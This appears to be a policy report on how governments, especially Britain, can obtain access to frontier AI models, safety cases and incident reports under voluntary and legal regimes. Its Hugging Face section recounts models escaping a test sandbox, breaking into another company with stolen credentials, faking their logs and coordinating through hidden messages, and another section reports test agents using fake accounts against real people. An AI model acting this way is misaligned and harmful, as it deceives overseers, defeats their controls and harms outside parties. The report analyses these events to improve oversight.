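President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The Accord now has deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

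Wang and colleagues had recommended that voluntary commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and allow the public to check them. The dates make the new commitments more precise than the 2023 ones, so in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. The commitments are less well suited to each company's role, since Nvidia mainly makes chips and its auditor will need to examine different things from OpenAI's. Public checking will also be limited if the companies name their auditors but don't reveal which records the auditors saw. The auditors will start before the standards are ready, so the first audits may be hard to compare.

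An outside audit also doesn't give a government early access to a model, because the company hires the auditor and officials will learn only what the contract allows the auditor to share. A government that wants to use these audits should ask to see the contracts before it asks for the reports.

### The case for and against voluntary access

Voluntary channels are fast. OpenAI fixed a serious flaw within one business day of CAISI's report, without waiting for anyone to establish whether the law required it to. Companies may also be more candid with a body that can't fine them. Anthropic gave government testers details of its known weaknesses. OpenAI was willing to build special versions of its systems for testers because they and its engineers trusted each other, and it would be difficult to require this by law.

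The 2025 work is good evidence that voluntary testing can find and fix important flaws, but it does not compare voluntary testing with legally required testing.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can refuse access or grant it too late to affect a release. AISI also depends on developers for access to the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The most serious weakness is that a government may not get access when it needs it most. Mythos 5.1, a specialised model for cybersecurity and life sciences, was the kind of model that officials most want to test and that another government most wants to control. If AISI tests nine models out of ten but misses the most dangerous one, the 90% access rate gives ministers false reassurance.

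Governments should therefore use voluntary channels to learn about models and help fix them, but shouldn't approve a safety case on the assumption that access will continue. They can also watch for signs that a channel is failing.

| Warning sign | What to record |
|---|---|
| Access comes later with each model | Days between working accounts and release |
| Testers get only the public version | Versions requested and versions received |
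| The developer accepts findings but doesn't act on them | Share of reported flaws that testers have confirmed as fixed |
| Testers elsewhere get a model that AISI doesn't | Which outside bodies tested each release |
| Criticism softens before talks about the next model | Differences between draft and final reports |

Friendly public statements reveal very little. For example, Jones reported that when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

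The number of days is the simplest measure of early access. Suppose a developer gives AISI 30 days with one model, then 21, 12 and 5 days with the next three. The developer has still provided access before every release, and can blame a busy schedule each time. AISI should raise the trend with the developer after the third model. If the fourth window is shorter still, AISI should tell the minister before the release which tests it had no time to run.

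## Legal duties to report

The EU and California require developers of the most capable models to give officials some information. New York's law will do the same from 1 January 2027, but Britain has no equivalent. Unlike a memorandum, these laws don't depend on goodwill. Their weakness is in how they define what must be reported. Lawyers and officials still disagree about whether any of them required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

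### What developers must send

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

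The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models fills in the details. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in some other way.

Signatories send the EU AI Office their safety framework and a Model Report for each model. The Model Report is the closest thing to a safety case in these laws, because the developer must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. But the report is due only when the model goes on sale in the EU, and a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer doesn't need approval to release the model,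 so the AI Office may start reading the report when people are already using the model.

California's SB 53 requires less. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. The report need only summarize their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

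New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Deaths, serious harm, serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Much as in California |
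| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

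A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU a fine of $600 million, but would owe at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The state's attorney general enforces the California law, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

The laws also differ in what happens after the first report. Under the EU Code, a developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

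All three regimes limit what officials can make public, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law.

### Start dates, amendments and federal law

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's later work on amending the AI Act has mostly concerned separate rules for high-risk systems.

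SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its incident rules had not changed by May, when the legal database Counsel Stack stored the codified version, but California is now considering major additions. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and use, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these proposals is law yet.

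Congress could override the states' laws but has passed nothing comparable. The US still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted after the incident. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing an AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

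SB 53 also lets developers follow federal standards in place of its own incident rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's incident rules, but it breaks state law if it fails to follow that document. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that made this declaration.

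### How officials can look behind a document

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's software interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

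If a Model Report says that a monitor covers every training run, the AI Office could demand the list of runs and compare it with the developer's computing records. If the developer deliberately or carelessly sent an incomplete list, the Commission could fine it even if the missing runs had caused no harm. In June 2026, a reviewer would have needed this power to demand records in order to find the runs that OpenAI wasn't monitoring.

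Under SB 53, California's emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but it has no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can investigate suspected violations using general powers, which include issuing subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence).

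In September 2026 California passed two laws on outside checking. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors can carry out the audits the law covers. SB 53 still doesn't oblige a developer to hire an auditor. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI supported both bills.

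New York requires developers to report to a department that already supervises banks and insurers. Its staff are used to questioning reluctant companies, but the department's new office will need to find people who understand AI.

### The FTC's demands

A government can also use a power that is not specific to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The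 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

Mission Local reported that members of Congress had already asked OpenAI for key records on the Hugging Face incident, with little success. A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force, but if a company ignores the FTC, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

The FTC also doesn't have to show that an incident injured anyone or that a model exceeded a computing threshold. It can compare a company's promises with its records. For example, if a developer told customers that it monitored all its agents, the FTC could demand the logs and look for agents that weren't monitored.

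The power is poorly suited to reviewing safety cases, though. The FTC began its investigation that summer, after the models had escaped. Its lawyers are investigating whether a company broke consumer law, and a company can be completely honest about a dangerous model. The documents go to the FTC, so the specialists at CAISI, who could best interpret them, may not see them. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so its answers will probably be guarded.

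### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes, the models were in a closed environment whose only route out was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

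Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It published a disclosure on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by 21 July, so the deadlines in the table run from that date. If it knew earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier.

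| Law | Did OpenAI have to report? | Latest deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Disputed | 26 July, to the EU AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The state says no, but there is an argument for yes | 5 August, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No, because it hadn't started | 24 July, had it been in force |
| UK | No duty under any AI law | None |

#### The EU's research exemption

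The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and specifically includes cyberattacks, so the incident fits its wording well. But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this puts such tests outside the law's scope (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

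Their argument is strongest for the unreleased model that took part. It is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, because the exclusion covers only work before release. A broad exemption also fits poorly with the rest of the Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission once they know a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. They can know this before training is complete.

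The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which could describe what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not intended its models to leave. A court could reasonably decide that an exemption for laboratory work shouldn't apply once a model has left the laboratory, but the text doesn't clearly say so.

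OpenAI could also object that the Code goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, property, infrastructure and rights but has no separate category for cyberattacks. It could add that the Commission's power to impose fines began a week after the latest reporting deadline.

The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Those investigations may settle how broadly the exemption applies.

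#### California's definition

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident supports this. It covers theft of a model or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

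The last part of the definition is less clear. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack.

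The law excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. That isn't obviously an evaluation of whether a model will falsify its developer's logs.

The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test put nobody in danger of mass harm. The attorney general could reply that hundreds of agents jointly evading control and attacking another company is the kind of evidence the condition describes. The attorney general's argument seems at least as good. Snow gave his opinion before the investigators published their findings in late August, so the state may not have had the evidence about the logs. The office has not changed its position, and told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to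 make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline wouldn't have solved this problem, because developers don't have to report an incident that doesn't meet the definition.

#### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, before any of the possible deadlines. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. About a week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026).

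In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a fuller account, reporting that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate run that day, another model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential.

These warning signs make it hard to say when the reporting period should start. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. Under SB 53, the period starts when a developer discovers the incident, so a company that is slow to investigate its own alerts gets more time to report. The EU Code is stricter, because the period can start when a developer has good reason to suspect that its model was involved.

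OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May. They agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still found a great deal, including the faked logs. But the terms kept them from finding out what staff saw in May and how they responded, which is what a government reviewing OpenAI's next safety case would most want to know.

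Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the gaps in monitoring sooner but could easily have missed them too, being only once a year.

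### Can California use what it receives?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. AEI similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

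The means of checking what companies report are less developed than the duties to report. Ziosi and co-authors say that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They also identify choices that will shape the system for years, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

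The Hugging Face case supports their concern about missing information. In a November announcement, the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Yet state officials had said the best-known of them wasn't reportable. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps its current reading of the law, the summary could omit most of the incidents that worried the governor.

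A short summary could mean that companies had failed to report incidents, rather than that they had none to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office could check by comparing the reports it receives with incidents that companies, victims and journalists have made public. For each missing incident, it could ask the developer why the incident didn't qualify for reporting. The law doesn't force the developer to answer, but a refusal would help the attorney general decide what to investigate.

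Widening the definition would create more work for officials. If five developers each reported 40 incidents and near misses a month, spending three hours on every report would take 600 hours, or about four full-time specialists. Spending 15 minutes sorting each report and then eight hours on each of the 20 most serious would take 210 hours, which two people could manage. The second method depends on the sorter's knowledge, because an official who doesn't know why faked logs matter might not select a report about them for full review.

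California has started to recruit people who could do this. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers is at OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for the few people who know the law well.

### What Britain can't demand

British ministers can ask a developer for a model, a safety case or an incident report, but no AI law requires the developer to provide one. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Manchester, the company might have reported the attack to the National Cyber Security Centre without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI wouldn't have had to tell AISI that its models had done it.

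*Guardrails for growth*, the November report from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. Half of them concern information:

- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of safety claims
- no duty to provide evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- too little protection for whistleblowers

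The other gaps concern what the government could do with that information. Britain hasn't defined which risks are acceptable, and it has too few controls on training and internal use. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model. Safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak, and people lack adequate ways to get compensation for harm. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

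A law wouldn't remove every obstacle. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the committee describes these companies as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. The UK could attach duties to selling a model in the country, as the EU does, but a developer might then delay its UK release. These duties also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only in its San Francisco offices, unless Parliament made reporting on internal models a condition of selling other models in the UK.

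After senior officials gave evidence in October, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said they had admitted that ministers still hadn't decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles, which he called the start of a new conversation. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

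| Principle | What Burnham said | What a law would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control at every level | People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | Who can order a company to stop, and on what evidence |
| Transparency | Developers should share what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly | What counts as an incident, the deadline and the recipient |
| Independent verification | Independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies | Who appoints the experts and what they have a right to see |
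| AI for good | Developers should concentrate on getting models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones | Which releases need restrictions, and who decides |

The second and third principles currently impose no legal duties, but they would close some of the committee's gaps if Parliament made them binding. Byrne asked about Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence and whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He linked the principles to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. An international agreement could cover companies that British law can't, but it will probably take longer than a domestic reporting rule.

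Such a rule could avoid California's main problem if it defined an incident by what the model did. For example, a developer could have to report within three days whenever its model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment. The Hugging Face attack would qualify under that definition, whoever designed the test and whether or not anyone was hurt. The rule should let the developer send a short first notice and add details later, because a company that has to explain everything at once has a reason to delay. AISI would need to receive the reports directly, because a regulator that sorts them only by the number of customers affected could easily miss that three small incidents had the same unusual cause.

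### Whistleblowers

Every duty described so far relies on the developer to notice a problem and report it. An employee can do so when the company doesn't. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. MPs heard both accounts on the same day and didn't need any company's permission to hear from the former employees.

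Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge gets out of date. Current employees risk losing well-paid jobs if they report a problem, so legal protection matters most for them.

SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Covered employees can report to the attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

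An engineer who maintains OpenAI's computing clusters might be the first to notice that some runs had no monitor. That engineer's job isn't to assess catastrophic risk, so SB 53's special whistleblower protection might not apply. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports that an employer has broken a law, and leaving a run unmonitored may be legal. A better rule would protect anyone working for the developer, including contractors, who reasonably believes that the information they report shows a serious risk.

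The EU has a more direct route for reporting. The AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The research exemption could also cause problems here, because an employee who reports an escape during testing may not know whether it counts as a breach.

British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to their employer or to bodies on an official list. If ministers want staff at AI companies to report to AISI, they should make sure AISI is on that list and that staff know it. AISI should also keep those reports from the people who negotiate access to models, because they have a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

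A whistleblower's account can be mistaken, or biased by a dispute with a manager, so reviewers need to check it. It is most useful when it identifies the exact records to request. For example, OpenAI could easily deny a general claim that its monitoring is poor, but if a whistleblower pointed to the alerts from the second week of May, an official with the EU's powers could demand them. AISI could only ask for them and record whether the company refused.

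## Protecting shared information and passing it on

Developers can't control what happens to information after they give it to a government, whether they share it by choice or because a law requires it. An official might lose it, release it to a journalist, pass it to another agency or use it in court. These risks give developers several reasons to hold information back, and each reason needs its own remedy.

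### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Suppose Heron's developer spent two years finding a better way to train it. If a description of the method leaked, a rival could copy it in weeks. But most safety cases also contain plenty that rivals already know. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. They think a developer can also show sensitive commercial material to a government at little risk, provided the government's information security is good.

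The developer should therefore mark confidential passages individually, with a reason and an expiry date for each. This takes staff time, and companies will be tempted to mark too much. Expiry dates help because research secrets don't last long. A training method that only one company knows in March may be published by December.

Other details could endanger the public, such as a working method for getting past Heron's filter. Bommasani and colleagues recommend describing risks publicly in general terms and disclosing specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can fix them. Those people may work for several companies, because an attack on one language model often works on others. If AISI tells only Heron's developer, users of rival models remain exposed, but telling six companies gives six groups of people a working attack. AISI could describe the type of weakness to the other companies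 and withhold the exact prompts. Their engineers might then need several days to reproduce the attack.

### Public-records requests

AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act exempts trade secrets and information that officials received in confidence. But officials must weigh the public interest before withholding a trade secret, and a tribunal can overrule them. A developer therefore can't be certain that a document will stay private.

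California removed most of this uncertainty by exempting developers' incident reports from its public-records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain the reports and check whether officials responded sensibly. A narrower remedy is for officials to promise to consult the developer before releasing anything, then decide passage by passage what to release, though this gives the developer less certainty and officials more work.

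A developer might instead let officials read a document without keeping a copy, since a department can't release what it doesn't hold. But if Heron caused serious harm two years later, the government's only record of the safety case would be its reviewers' notes. To prevent this, the developer could agree to keep the original for ten years and give the government its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changed the file, the code would no longer match.

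### Classified information

Sometimes the government has secret information that developers and reviewers need. An intelligence agency might learn that foreign hackers plan to steal Heron, but be unable to tell the engineers who protect it because they lack security clearance. Reviewers without clearance could also accept the developer's security claims without knowing about the threat.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on a study of seven American security regimes and interviews with experts in government and industry. It recommends that the US government appoint a single lead contact for AI developers, create faster channels for classified intelligence and help vet developers' staff through existing screening programmes. But vetting is slow and would probably exclude some foreign engineers. A single contact is easy to find but may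 become a bottleneck.

An agency can also write an unclassified warning, for example that attackers are targeting contractors' laptops, without revealing how it knows. The developer can act on the warning but can't judge how reliable it is.

### Competition law

Competition law limits what rival companies can tell each other. If two developers discuss the prices or release dates of their next models, both may compete less, and the authorities could treat the exchange as collusion. Sharing technical warnings carries much less risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

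The law is less clear when several developers agree to delay their models until they have all fixed a flaw. The delay might protect the public, but it also involves competitors agreeing to withhold products. A cautious lawyer may advise against even discussing it. The government could avoid the problem by asking each company separately to wait, so that the companies make no agreement with each other.

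For routine warnings, Mitch and colleagues suggest clearer legal protection and an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like the ones banks and electricity companies use. The centre could remove commercial details before passing a warning on, though this editing would take time and might remove something another developer needed. Any exemption from competition law should cover only listed safety subjects, and officials should be able to read the minutes of meetings, because companies could use a broad exemption to coordinate their business plans.

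### How aviation encourages people to report mistakes

Developers may also be less candid if a regulator or an opposing lawyer could use what they write against them.

American aviation had a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed there on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

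Bommasani and colleagues cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

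- sent NASA a report within ten days
- broke the rule by accident, without showing a lack of competence
- has had no FAA violations in the previous five years

People now send the system roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. Many are therefore willing to use it, but this figure doesn't show how many would report without immunity, since confidentiality and professional habit also encourage them.

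A version for AI could protect a developer whose staff accidentally left a training run unmonitored, if the developer reports it within ten days of finding out. The protection wouldn't apply if managers had deliberately switched the monitor off or if someone had been hurt. It should cover the report but not the logs, so that a regulator or an injured person could still obtain the logs and prove what happened. The drawback is that officials might know about a serious failure and be unable to punish it.

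Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but any expert could guess which developer had written a report about Heron. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from legal limits on how officials use the reports.

Bommasani and colleagues also worry about reporting fatigue from having to use several separate systems. If Heron's developer reported 30 incidents and near misses a month to each of four authorities, and each report took 90 minutes, it would spend 180 hours a month on forms. Tired staff might copy old answers or decide that borderline events don't count. A shared form could cut the time to about 45 hours, but the authorities would first have to agree on what an incident is. A shared database would also be an attractive target for hackers.

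Britain could settle these questions before it creates a duty to report. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government plans to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would carry out the measures.

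### Choosing how to give access

A reviewer rarely needs every document in the same form, so an agreement can combine several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graded access, in which most staff see a summary and a few see everything | A long safety case with a few secret parts | Most staff can't check the conclusions |
| Reading at the developer's offices | Training methods and working attacks | Reviewers can't easily run their own analysis, and the developer may see what interests them |
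| A secure government computer system | Raw results that reviewers need to recalculate | It is expensive, and one break-in could expose several companies |
| Limits on use | Frank internal memos | Officials may be unable to act on what they learn |
| Separate technical and enforcement staff | Near misses and known weaknesses | Enforcers need their own experts and may have to request the same evidence again |

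For Heron, 40 officials might read a two-page summary, eight might read the full safety case on a government system, and only three might see the working attacks, at the developer's offices. At least two of those three should have the expertise to judge the attacks, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

Separating technical staff from enforcers is fairly easy in Britain because AISI has no enforcement powers. It's harder at the EU AI Office, which both assesses models and enforces the rules, so the office would need an internal barrier between the two groups. Under either arrangement, written exceptions should require technical staff to pass on evidence of an immediate danger to life, or of a developer deliberately lying to them. Developers should know about these exceptions before they share anything.

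### The government's own security

A developer should also examine the government's security before sharing a dangerous model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts. The institute ran the test 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, including one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AI agents acted against real people or organisations.

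The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it had no real-time monitoring designed for these tests. It also acknowledged that, as models became more capable, it had been too slow to reconsider whether giving them open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

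The incident suggests that AISI's precautions had fallen behind the models it was testing, which would reasonably worry a developer deciding whether to send AISI its next model. It is much weaker evidence about how well AISI protects documents, because it wasn't a leak of company secrets and the agents didn't break into AISI's other systems.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It could then resume most testing, though some security work remained. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause, so even with early access, AISI couldn't have run the paused tests on the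 model before release.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Reviewers should expect the same of a developer's containment, and AISI could likewise write a short safety case for its own handling of models and documents, then ask the NCSC and developers to look for reasons the case might fail. The case should cover who has access, how AISI would detect a breach, how quickly it would tell the developer, and when it deletes files. This work would leave specialists less time to test models, and the public could see only a summary, because a full description of the defences would help attackers.

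AISI also planned an independent review of the incident by METR. METR lists AISI as a partner, so developers might reasonably want a second reviewer without that connection.

### Passing information to other agencies

Suppose AISI finds that Heron can break into the kind of network that hospitals use. The NCSC needs to know which attacks work, which defences stop them and when the developer plans to release the model, but not how the developer trained it. Before passing anything on, an AISI official should write down what decision the recipient has to make and send only what that decision requires. The NCSC should ask AISI before sharing the information further.

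Some developers will worry about what the NCSC might do with the information they share. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which sometimes keeps software flaws secret for use in its own operations instead of reporting them so they can be fixed. If Heron finds a flaw in a popular email program, its developer may want the manufacturer to fix it immediately. The agreement should therefore state whether GCHQ can keep such a flaw secret.

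Sometimes officials also need to warn a private company. AISI told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, about its testing incident before publishing the report. The two worked together to remove what an agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. An access agreement should let the institute give such warnings without waiting for the developer's permission.

### What to share with other governments

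*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a framework for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. According to AISI, the network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

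An institute would first consider whether sharing could build trust, improve other institutes' abilities or help them agree. If so, it would answer two questions:

1. Is any of the information sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it speed up research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, but might still share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

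| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default ("no brainers") | Evaluation standards, definitions of incidents, testing software, lessons about running an institute |
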